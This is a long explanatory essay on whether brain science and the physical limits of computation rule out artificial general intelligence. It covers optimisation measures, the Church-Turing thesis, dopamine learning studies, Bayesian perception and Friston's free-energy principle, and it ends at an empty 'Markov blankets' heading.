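# Do brain science and the physical limits of computation constrain general artificial intelligence?

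## What would it mean for brain science or physics to limit general AI?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and do well at a very wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the learner for. Humans have it, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be the same ability in a machine. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build AGI in the coming decade. Some philosophers, mathematicians and brain scientists argue that the companies cannot succeed, however much money or skill they have. They suggest that the brain may do something no program can do, or that the learning problem may be too hard for any computer that physics allows. Their opponents answer that the brain is made of matter and has general intelligence, so matter can produce it. Many of them add that intelligence is a form of optimisation, which machines already do well.

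The debate is hard to follow because its main terms, "general", "optimise", "compute" and "limit", each have a strict sense and several loose ones. An argument that works with one sense may fail with another.

### General intelligence

Most definitions of general AI use human ability as the standard. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines it as AI with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at the same laboratory, sets a lower standard of roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. It also adopts the Legg-Hutter score, which is defined without reference to people. The score is an agent's average performance over all the tasks that a computer program could define, with simpler tasks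 counting for more. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but it is useful for picturing intelligence as a continuous scale on which human level is one region.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner, denies that general intelligence exists. He argued in a podcast that people only seem general to themselves, and that they play chess badly because they lack the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers his remarks and the reply Hassabis posted in December 2025, that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis grants that every finite system must specialise to some degree, so the two men disagree more about the meaning of "general" than about human beings. If it means "over a very wide range", people can be general and still play mediocre chess, and a machine with the same breadth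 and weaknesses would also qualify. LeCun's point does count against anyone who assumes that a general intelligence must be best at everything.

### Optimisation, and how to count it

An optimisation process reliably moves a system towards states that rank high on some measure, from many starting points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way to put a number on it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take all the outcomes that could have occurred and rank them by preference. Count those at least as good as the outcome that did occur, and compare that count with the total:

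optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome in the best millionth of the possibilities scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, and an outcome in the best trillionth scores about 40. Each additional bit halves the fraction of possibilities that are at least as good. If some outcomes are more likely than others to occur by chance, each is weighted by that probability instead of being counted equally.

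The number of bits depends heavily on the space of possible outcomes. A task with 1,024 equally likely outcomes can never yield more than 10 bits, however able the solver, because hitting the single best one scores 10 bits. Commenters on the post complained about this, and also that the measure leaves out how many attempts the process needed. A lucky guess and a year of labour score the same if they produce the same outcome. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which includes economy and breadth, and does not equate it with the number of bits.

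He also limits when the label is worth using. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to do so adds nothing. Talk of optimisation helps when an observer can predict the outcome but not the steps, as when someone expects a grandmaster to beat a novice but can't foresee the moves. On this account, the label's usefulness depends partly on the observer, since a mind able to track every neuron in the grandmaster's head would not need it.

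Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) identifies optimizing systems by their physical behaviour rather than by anyone's preferences. Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states (the "basin of attraction"), and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of the error (x² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 1.2 while the program is running, it still settles on 1.41421. A negative guess leads to minus the square root instead, so the basin is narrower than Flint allows. A team of builders with a blueprint behaves in the same way. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders put it back in the morning. A satellite does not behave this way, because it has no tendency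 to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

Flint's class of optimising systems includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, but only as a weak case, because a small barrier would stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom is a stronger optimiser because it could lift the ball over the barrier. The class excludes a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass. Optimisation in this sense is therefore not enough for intelligence, and some useful AI systems lack it. His definition also doesn't require learning, which general intelligence needs because a generally intelligent system must reach good outcomes in surroundings that nobody described to it beforehand.

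### Three claims that get run together

"Intelligence is optimisation" can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that an observer can describe intelligent behaviour as maximising something, whether or not the system contains that objective. This is as-if optimisation, and it requires so little of a system that even the ball in the valley can be described as minimising its height.

A stronger claim is that intelligent systems contain an objective, meaning an inner representation of a goal that guides what they do. Flint's retargetability gives a rough test for this. If a robot moves a vase to one spot, changing a few of its memory registers will make it move the vase to another. No such small change will make a ball in a valley roll up the wall. A tree is in between, because giving its leaves a new target shape would mean editing the genes in all of its cells.

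The strongest claim is that one optimiser could serve for all tasks. The theoretical candidate is AIXI, an idealised agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but no computer can run it. The "no free lunch" theorems also limit how well any single method can perform across all problems.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. If neuroscientists showed that the brain has many local mechanisms but no master objective, that would count against an explicit objective in humans. An as-if description might still fit the brain, though, and engineers could build a machine with a similar collection of mechanisms. A successful as-if description of the brain also does not explain how to build one.

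### The existence argument

The argument from the brain is short:

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. Their brains produce it.
3. The brain is a physical system, and physical law governs everything it does.
4. So a physical system with general intelligence is possible.

Hassabis relies on this argument when he calls the brain the "only existence proof" of general intelligence known so far. Its conclusion is modest and doesn't establish whether such a system could run on silicon, what it would cost, when it might be built, or whether people are clever enough to build it.

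The philosopher David Chalmers gives two longer arguments that people can build AI in *The Singularity* (2010). The first is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. An emulation here is a simulation of the brain's inner processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or any intelligence of its own, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it too, and faster.

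Critics have disputed nearly every step. Some dualists hold that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, which would make premise 3 false. John Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems cannot prove, to argue that people surpass any machine. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block accepted that an emulation might reproduce the behaviour, but denied that it must have a mind or real intelligence. Chalmers concedes that the evolutionary argument also has a weakness, since evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

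Chalmers replies to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that an artificial system need not be a computer in the usual sense. If the brain relies on some exotic quantum process, engineers might build devices that rely on it as well. He sets aside the objection from Searle and Block by measuring intelligence through behaviour, as this section's opening definition also does. The remaining objection is dualism. Chalmers has sympathy for some forms of it but sees little evidence for the strong form that would block the argument, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. That assessment seems right. Someone who accepts that the brain is physical has little reason to deny that general intelligence is physically possible, but could more reasonably deny that a digital computer could have it.

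### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

People often fill that last gap with the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached independently in the 1930s. Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. The thesis is that such a machine can carry out any calculation that a person with unlimited patience but no insight could do with pencil and paper by following a finite list of exact instructions.

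The Church-Turing thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* notes that writers on the mind regularly inflate it into the claim that a Turing machine can imitate any machine or physical system. The physicist David Deutsch did make a claim of that kind in 1985, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is a different claim and needs its own support, which logic alone cannot supply. An imaginary machine that did each step in half the time of the step before would finish infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first, and could solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. Logic doesn't rule out such a machine, so if nobody can build one, the reason lies in physics.

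Whether any real device can compute more than a Turing machine can is an open question, though Genewein and colleagues say it is widely believed that none can. If none can, a computer with enough time and memory could simulate a brain. A practical simulation might need less of both, since it only has to be close enough to preserve the behaviour. Hassabis goes further and holds that the brain, as a rough Turing machine, could in theory learn anything computable. That does not follow, because a machine that can run every program may have no good way of finding the one it needs.

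### Five kinds of limit

Writers who speak of a "limit" on AI may have any of the following in mind.

| Kind of limit | What it would forbid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Any algorithm for the problem, whatever its time and memory (the problem is *uncomputable*) | A program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |
| Complexity | An affordable solution to every large instance, though a solution exists in principle (the problem is *intractable*) | Checking every possible shape of a protein |
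| Physical | A machine faster, denser or more frugal than the laws of nature permit | Signals faster than light; erasing a bit for less heat than the Landauer limit |
| Engineering and economic | Nothing for ever; only machines that nobody can yet build or pay for | Shortages of chips, power or training data |
| Modelling and knowledge | An accurate model or forecast of some system | Weather too far ahead for the precision of the measurements |

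Logical limits are the most absolute kind, and they are common. One can number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers have no program that writes out their digits. However, no person is known to have a general method for such problems either. To argue that a logical limit is an obstacle to AGI, one must also claim that human minds do something uncomputable, and that claim is the difficult one to defend.

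Complexity limits need similar care, because many of them apply to the hardest instances of a problem, which may be much harder than the instances that occur in practice. According to Hassabis, an average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, and trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Yet DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes are plausible, and it predicts many structures well enough for biologists to use. This is consistent with complexity theory, but it shows that a problem can be tractable even when searching through every possibility is not.

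A limit on modelling would stop AGI only if its builders had to understand or predict the system they were building. Evolution produced the brain without a model of it. Engineering and economic limits are the least permanent, but they could well decide what happens this century. The existence argument does little to show that these limits can be overcome, because the brain is evidence of what living tissue, rather than a chip, can do with the energy a brain uses.

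### A bar below, a ceiling above

Limits also differ in where they lie. A bar would keep machines from ever reaching human level, while a ceiling would cap how far any system could go beyond it. The existence argument applies only to the bar, since a working human brain is no evidence that anything can outdo one. Chalmers and Genewein and colleagues offer informed judgements, not measurements, of where a ceiling might lie. Chalmers finds it implausible that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or at a local peak that is hard to improve on, and he doubts that human processing comes anywhere near what physics permits. Genewein and colleagues likewise think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least once one counts large groups of AI systems, which can copy themselves exactly and pool what they learn. They still expect logic, complexity and physics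 to limit a superintelligence.

A ceiling on intelligence can apply to brains and computers alike, as the speed of light does, and its defenders need only work out how high it is. Anyone who argues that artificial systems are barred from general intelligence must name something that the brain has and explain why no artificial system could have it.

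## Does the brain work by optimising something?

Several leading accounts describe the brain as an optimiser that changes its own connections to improve some measure, which is roughly how engineers train AI systems. This similarity makes it harder for a critic to name something that the brain has and machines lack. Neuroscientists disagree about what the measure is. Candidates include future reward, the accuracy of perception, a bound on surprise (the free-energy principle), and a large collection of local targets with no overall target.

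### Dopamine and prediction errors

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain neurons in the midbrain release across wide areas of the brain. It is clearly involved in reward. Cocaine prolongs its effects, and rats press bars to stimulate dopamine pathways, often choosing this over food. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) used recordings from single neurons in monkeys to propose a more exact role. In one task, a monkey learned to reach for a lever when a light came on in order to receive a reward. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the reward. Several days later, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the reward. If no reward came, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the reward was due.

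This pattern matches the error signal in temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed for machines in the 1980s. At each moment the learner estimates V, the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Successive estimates ought to agree with each other and with the rewards that arrive. Any mismatch is an error, δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

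Here r is the current reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The learner then adds αδ to V(now), where α is its learning rate.

Suppose a light comes on one step before a drop of juice worth 1, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0. On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for the juice step rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error for the light step is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225, while the error at the juice shrinks to 0.5. After many trials, the estimates settle at 0.9 for the light and 1 for the juice, and both errors disappear. An error of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 remains when the light appears, because nothing predicts it. If the juice then fails to come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The monkeys' neurons showed the same pattern, with a burst of firing at the light, no response to the expected juice,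 and a dip when the juice was missing.

The formula also explains why a rat, once it has learned that a light predicts food, learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error left to learn from.

In the original theory, every dopamine neuron works from the same estimate, the average reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested a newer idea from AI, in which different units learn different estimates. If a reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, a unit that weights good and bad surprises equally will settle at 0.5. A unit that gives good surprises three times the weight will settle at 0.75, where three times the gap up to 1 equals the gap down to 0. Together, units with different weightings store the spread of possible rewards as well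 as the average.

Dabney and colleagues looked for this spread in recordings from mice that received drops of liquid in seven sizes. If all the neurons shared one estimate, they should all treat a given drop as better than expected or all treat it as worse. But a 5-microlitre drop made 13 of 40 neurons fire above their baseline and 10 fire below it. The neurons that gave more weight to good surprises also tended to need a larger drop to fire above baseline, as the theory requires. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, so the scheme may extend beyond dopamine neurons.

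These findings support the view that the brain does more than behave as if it were optimising, since some neurons appear to carry a quantity that an optimiser would need. But the formula takes the reward r as given, so it does not explain why juice is rewarding or how much juice is worth compared with safety or company.

### A rival account of dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, deny that dopamine carries this error. They suggest that when something important happens, an animal searches its memory for cues that came before it more often than chance would predict, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Their model reproduces many of the classic results, including the rat's failure to learn about the sound, so they designed eleven tests for which the two theories give different predictions.

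In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. Their dopamine response to the drops rose over time in every mouse. If dopamine signals surprise about reward, the response should have started high and fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they had not needed to learn that sugar was good. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. The mice learned to wait. Their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, although a later reward should be worth less.

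A later experiment from the same laboratory is evidence against the assumption that animals learn a fixed amount from each experience. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of mice to link a tone with sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and the other about 600. The 60-second group needed 94 pairings on average and the 600-second group needed 8.8, so both learned in about the same total time. When the researchers rewarded only half the tones, which doubled the time between rewards, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn.

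The standard temporal-difference model that Burke and colleagues tested could not reproduce this rule. A version whose learning rate they scaled by hand came closer but still fitted less well than the backward-looking model. They accept that a modified error theory might explain another of their findings, that the dip at a missing reward appears long after the response to the tone. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* makes a similar concession about the gradual rises in dopamine that sometimes precede a reward. Error models could be adjusted to match how these rises depend on the time between trials, but there is no clear principled reason for the adjustment.

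There is also evidence against the backward-looking theory. Qian and colleagues weakened a learned link between a cue and a reward by adding extra rewards. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they followed another cue, and Qian and colleagues took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat different cues as equivalent. If some cue comes before every reward, a general link between cues and rewards survives and protects the original one. That could be right, but it requires adding an assumption to the backward-looking theory.

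Other researchers accept that dopamine signals prediction errors but argue that these errors need not be about reward. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues presented a cue after a reward instead of before it. Animals still learned associations with the cue, but not when the researchers silenced dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue. The researchers conclude that dopamine is a general teaching signal and does not carry value as such.

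The new results seriously weaken the textbook version of the error theory. They do much less to weaken the idea, which both theories assume, that animals learn to meet their needs better. They most weaken the claim that brains and AI systems have arrived at the same algorithm.

### Is perception optimal?

Bayesian theories of perception say that the brain combines evidence in proportion to its reliability. Suppose someone judges the width of a block by sight and by touch. Sight suggests 50 mm with a typical error of 1 mm, and touch suggests 56 mm with a typical error of 2 mm. If the two errors are independent, the best weight for each sense is 1 divided by the square of its error:

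- sight: 1 ÷ 1² = 1, or 80% of the total weight
- touch: 1 ÷ 2² = 0.25, or 20% of the total weight
- combined estimate: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 56 = 51.2 mm

The typical error of the combined estimate is √(1 ÷ 1.25), or about 0.89 mm, which is smaller than the error of either sense alone. Expectations from past experience can be another source in the sum, with their own weight.

According to *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, most researchers who study the senses and movement think people come close to this ideal. Psychologists who study more deliberate judgement have concluded the opposite. For example, when people guess a stranger's occupation from a description, they ignore how common each occupation is.

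Even in perception the evidence is mixed. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected many failures in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), and urged researchers to stop asking whether perception is optimal and to model what people actually do. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists many studies in which people relied too heavily on one sense, and one in which humans and monkeys performed below the optimum on a fairly simple sorting task. Yeon and Rahnev's *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (2020) reports four experiments in which people chose among several options instead of the usual two. Their models indicated that most of the information in the sensory representation did not reach the decision stage.

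Poor performance can come from using the wrong rule or from using the right rule imprecisely, and many of the older studies could not tell which. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, autistic and non-autistic participants both took uncertainty into account as a Bayesian observer would, but they strayed further from the best decision boundary when the image had low contrast. This kind of imprecision is compatible with a brain that approximates Bayesian inference, and exact inference often requires too much computation to be practical. The theory is harder to reconcile with an observer who discards most of the evidence before deciding.

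Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a different complaint in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that Bayesian modellers have so much freedom in what they assume about a person's expectations, noise and goals that they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the block example, an answer of 53 mm may look like a mistake, but a modeller could make it the ideal answer by assuming that sight and touch are equally reliable.

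Bayesian modellers reply that the framework is a language for writing theories, and that each theory needs its own evidence. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea that an experiment could confirm the general claim that the brain is Bayesian. The more persuasive cue-combination experiments avoid the problem by measuring each sense on its own first, so the modeller has nothing to adjust when predicting the combined answer.

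### Rules of thumb, and what matching behaviour can prove

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that instead of optimising, people rely on heuristics, simple rules that ignore most of the available information. His best-known example is catching a ball. Once the ball is high in the air, a fielder can fix their gaze on it and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This brings the fielder to the right place, and they don't have to estimate the ball's speed, angle, spin and air resistance to calculate where it will land.

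Gigerenzer argues that such simple rules can predict better than complicated methods when data are scarce and the future may differ from the past, because complicated methods often mistake accidents in the data for patterns. A Bayesian may argue that a simple rule is then the optimal choice. Even if so, this would not show that the brain performs the calculation that justifies the rule, since evolution or trial and error could have supplied the rule directly.

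The fielder is still an optimising system in Alex Flint's physical sense, because a gust of wind changes the path of the run but not its outcome. Gigerenzer objects to the stronger idea that the fielder's brain represents a quantity and works out how to maximise it.

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) that an artificial network whose behaviour matches the brain's does not necessarily work as the brain does. Shared mechanisms would produce matching behaviour, but different mechanisms can too. For example, temporal-difference learning had fitted the classic dopamine recordings for a quarter of a century when Jeong and colleagues fitted many of them with a different algorithm.

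Matching evidence still has some value despite this worry. Scientists regularly infer causes from effects, and a match is stronger evidence when rival theories predict something else. Dabney and colleagues' finding about weights and drop sizes is somewhat stronger in this way, since measurement noise alone would not produce it.

### Many objectives or one

In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) argue that the brain optimises many objectives. In machine learning, a cost function is a formula that scores how badly a system is doing, and training adjusts the system to lower the score. Marblestone and colleagues propose that different brain areas have different cost functions. One area might reduce errors in movement, for instance, and another might reduce surprise at what the eyes see.

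Marblestone and colleagues make two specific claims that go beyond saying the brain behaves as if it were optimising something. The first is that the brain can work out how each neuron in a large network should change to improve the overall result. The crudest way would be to alter one connection slightly, check whether the result improved, and move on to the next, but a network with a million connections would need a million such tests for a single round of adjustment. Backpropagation, the standard method in AI, calculates all the adjustments together by passing the error backwards through the network. Many scientists once thought this biologically implausible. Marblestone and colleagues describe several circuits that could do it or something close to it, but nobody has yet found one in the brain.

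Their second claim is that evolution has shaped the cost functions and the order in which they operate. A baby's brain might first learn to notice faces using a crude built-in test, such as two dots above a line. Once this test has directed the baby's attention to real faces, other signals could train the brain to tell expressions apart. Similarly, a duckling imprints on its parent and can then use the parent as a guide for learning to forage. Each stage supplies the training signal for the next, so the animal needs little instruction from outside. Even a powerful general-purpose learner might not learn what a human child needs in the order the child needs it.

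In *Reward is enough*, the AI researchers Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the boldest case for a single objective. They propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that wants to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location, so it needs no separate goals for perception, memory or social skill. Many other rewards, such as avoiding pain or surviving longer, would require much the same abilities.

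Silver and colleagues argue that, in a rich enough world, learning to maximise one simple reward would produce abilities that nobody had specified. This is a stronger claim than saying that every behaviour maximises some reward, which anyone can make trivially true by choosing a reward to fit each behaviour. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, given only at the end of the game. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack with defence. They conjecture that a sufficiently good trial-and-error learner in a richer environment could reach general intelligence, although they do not specify its algorithm.

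TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that its defenders mostly point out that known solutions are consistent with it. The squirrel example has this weakness, because the squirrel's skills are consistent with learning from hunger but also with evolution having built in many of them separately. Silver and colleagues themselves accept that a newborn gazelle may have to flee a lion before it has had a chance to learn.

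*Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response, raises another problem, the use of a single number for reward. Silver and colleagues point out that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. But the total measures only how good an outcome was, not which need it met. Schultz and colleagues had already warned in 1997 that an animal with only such a signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

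Marblestone's view and Silver's could both be partly right. Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, and animals might have evolved many local objectives because these served that one end. The two views conflict over whether a learner could acquire the same abilities from reward alone with a practical amount of experience. AlphaZero could play as many games as its designers liked, under fixed rules and with a clear winner, whereas a child has far fewer attempts and much less exact feedback.

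### If the brain has no general objective

If Marblestone and colleagues are right, and nothing in the brain represents a general goal that all its parts serve, the brain would not be evidence that one optimiser can master every task, but the existence argument would still hold.

Engineers already train systems on several cost functions, change those functions during training, and make networks compete with each other. Marblestone and colleagues based much of their theory of the brain on these methods. The hard part of copying the brain would be finding the right objectives and putting them in the right order, which evolution had a long time to do. That could make AGI slow and expensive to build, especially if its designers had to rediscover the stages of human development one by one. Evolution's arrangement lets children learn from less experience, so designers might avoid some of that work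 by giving a machine far more experience than any child has.

Guest and Martin's point also applies to arguments against AI. If different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, then proof that the brain uses neither backpropagation nor prediction errors would not show that a machine using them cannot do what the brain does.

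## Does the free-energy principle reduce intelligence to minimising one quantity?

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has proposed that brains minimise one quantity, variational free energy, whenever they perceive, learn or act. His free-energy principle is the most ambitious of the theories that treat the brain as an optimiser, and its supporters also apply it to cells, societies and AI. If all intelligence did consist of minimising one quantity, engineers would know what to aim for, and any lower bound on that quantity might also limit intelligence.

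### Surprise, and why nobody can compute it

The argument starts from survival. A fish can live only in a narrow range of conditions, so anyone who checks on a living fish will almost always find it in water. Being out of water is an improbable state for a fish, though not for a cat. In information theory, the surprise of an observation is a measure of its improbability:

surprise = −ln p(observation)

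Surprise is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An observation that was certain to occur has a surprise of 0, and rarer observations have higher surprise. Creatures that stay within the conditions they can survive keep their average surprise low, so Friston describes them as minimising it.

The probability p comes from a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce sensations. To find p, a creature would have to add up the contributions of every possible combination of causes. If each cause is either present or absent, 100 causes have about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many for a brain to go through.

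### Free energy as a substitute

Variational free energy, F, is a substitute that a creature can often compute. It depends on the creature's current belief about the causes, q:

F = KL(q ‖ true posterior) − ln p(observation)

The true posterior is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from it. KL is the average over possible causes, weighted by q, of the logarithm of the ratio of q to the posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two beliefs are identical. F is therefore never smaller than the surprise.

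Suppose someone wakes up and sees wet grass. The chance of overnight rain was 0.2, and the grass is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 after a dry night.

- probability of wet grass: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- surprise: −ln 0.26 = 1.35 nats
- true posterior for rain: 0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 0.69

| Belief that it rained | KL from the true posterior | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
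| 0.69 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.47 |

The person can calculate F without knowing the posterior, even though the formula contains it, because F also equals the average, under q, of ln q − ln p(cause and observation). At a 50:50 belief this is 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.18) + 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.08) = 1.43, which uses neither the posterior nor the total of 0.26. The person could adjust the belief in whichever direction lowers F and arrive at 0.69 without applying Bayes' rule.

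This saves no work when there are only two possibilities. With 100 causes, it helps to consider only beliefs that treat the causes as independent, because such a belief takes just 100 numbers to write down. But if the causes are linked, none of these beliefs will match the posterior, and F will stay above the surprise however long the creature adjusts its belief.

F also equals complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, count this as a major advantage, because the complexity term penalises a learner for fitting chance patterns in the data with an elaborate explanation.

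### Predictive coding

Neurons might lower F through predictive coding. In a model of the visual cortex that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, higher areas send predictions to lower areas, which send back only the errors. The higher areas then revise their estimates until the errors are small. After training on pictures of natural scenes, some of the model's error units responded strongly to a short line and weakly to a longer one, as some real neurons do. Longer lines are common in natural scenes, so the higher areas predict them well and little error remains.

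If the errors follow bell curves, minimising F amounts to balancing the errors, each weighted by its reliability. In the earlier example of a block that measures 50 mm by sight and 56 mm by touch, sight had a weight of 1 and touch 0.25. At an estimate of 51.2 mm, sight pulls the estimate down by 1 × 1.2 and touch pulls it up by 0.25 × 4.8. Both equal 1.2, so the estimate stops there. This is the Bayesian answer, and a circuit could reach it by passing errors back and forth.

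### Active inference

Changing a belief can lower F only as far as the surprise. To lower the surprise itself, an animal must learn a better model or change what it senses. An animal whose model strongly predicts a body temperature of 37°C can make the prediction come true by shivering when it senses 35°C. Friston calls this account of behaviour active inference.

Planning requires a different quantity, because the creature has not yet made the observations that its plans will lead to. An active-inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G:

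G = −(expected information gain) − (expected value)

The value of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigns to it as a preferred outcome. Information gain is how much the agent expects its uncertainty to fall. Information gain answers the old objection that a creature avoiding surprise would shut itself in a dark, quiet room. A dark room offers little information, and a creature that expects to be well fed would also be increasingly surprised by its hunger there.

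Suppose the person from the earlier example is still in bed and could get up to look at the grass. Looking would on average cut their uncertainty about rain from 0.50 nats to 0.25, a gain of 0.25, but it is cold out of bed. If the model gives warmth a preferred probability of 0.67 and cold 0.33, being cold is worse than being warm by ln(0.67 ÷ 0.33), or about 0.7 nats. That is more than the gain from looking, so the person stays in bed. If the preferred probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the difference is only 0.2 nats, so the person gets up to look.

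### Testing it on living neurons

The free-energy principle is a mathematical description of systems that persist, and it does not specify any circuit. Predictive coding and active inference are process theories, which describe how a system might lower its free energy, and experiments can show that they are wrong about a particular system. Engineers can also use active inference as a design. *Free Energy Principle*, a wiki entry by Leventov and plex on the AI Alignment Forum, describes active inference as a rival to reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward.

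In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), including Friston, tested a process theory on cortical neurons from rat embryos. They grew the neurons in a dish on a grid of 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the stimulating electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, and the other half did the reverse. To respond to only one source, the neurons had to separate the mixed signals. Over 100 sessions, many neurons learned to do this.

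The researchers fitted a simple network model to the first 10 sessions and used free-energy minimisation to predict the other 90. They predicted the connection strengths with less than 4% error, and predicted more than 80% of the responses in the final session. Drugs that made the neurons too excitable or not excitable enough disrupted learning. The model reproduced this when the researchers set its prior probability that a source was on to 0.8 or 0.2, instead of the correct 0.5.

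*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review, calls this the most direct evidence so far that such cultures perform this kind of inference. The result is informative because the predictions could have failed. However, the researchers inferred the connection strengths by fitting their model to the recordings rather than measuring synapses directly. Their learning rule was also a version of an old one, that neurons strengthen their connections when they fire together, plus a term that keeps activity stable. Anyone who used the same rule would have made the same predictions without referring to free energy.

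### Could any evidence count against the principle?

Isomura and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the principle can describe any biological data and is therefore irrefutable. They reply that applying it to a particular system yields predictions, as it did in their experiment. This reply defends the process theories but not the principle itself, because if the neurons had behaved differently, the researchers would have had to give up only their model of the dish. They also cite a theorem that any system minimising a cost under uncertainty can count as performing Bayesian inference, which makes a refutation of the principle even harder to imagine.

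*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) accepts that a mathematical principle can't be falsified, and focuses instead on whether the principle applies to real systems and is useful there. It compares the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which physicists don't test alone either. They combine it with a formula for a particular system, derive how the system should move, and test the result.

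The comparison with least action is fair, but it sets a demanding standard, because least action has produced precise results across much of physics. Spector and Graham (2022), in a commentary on the debate, object that the free-energy principle doesn't identify the variables needed to understand how the brain works. A researcher has to add those variables from neuroscience, and they then provide most of the explanation.

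The description also fits too much. Friston and colleagues accept this, saying that it covers everything "from rocks to rockstars". A rock is not an agent in their view, but its interior still tracks the fact that its surroundings are below the melting point of rock. They add, correctly, that more elaborate systems can represent more of their surroundings. But if a rock and a person can both count as minimising the same quantity, the difference between them lies in their models of the world. The principle on its own therefore supports only as-if optimisation.

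### Markov blankets

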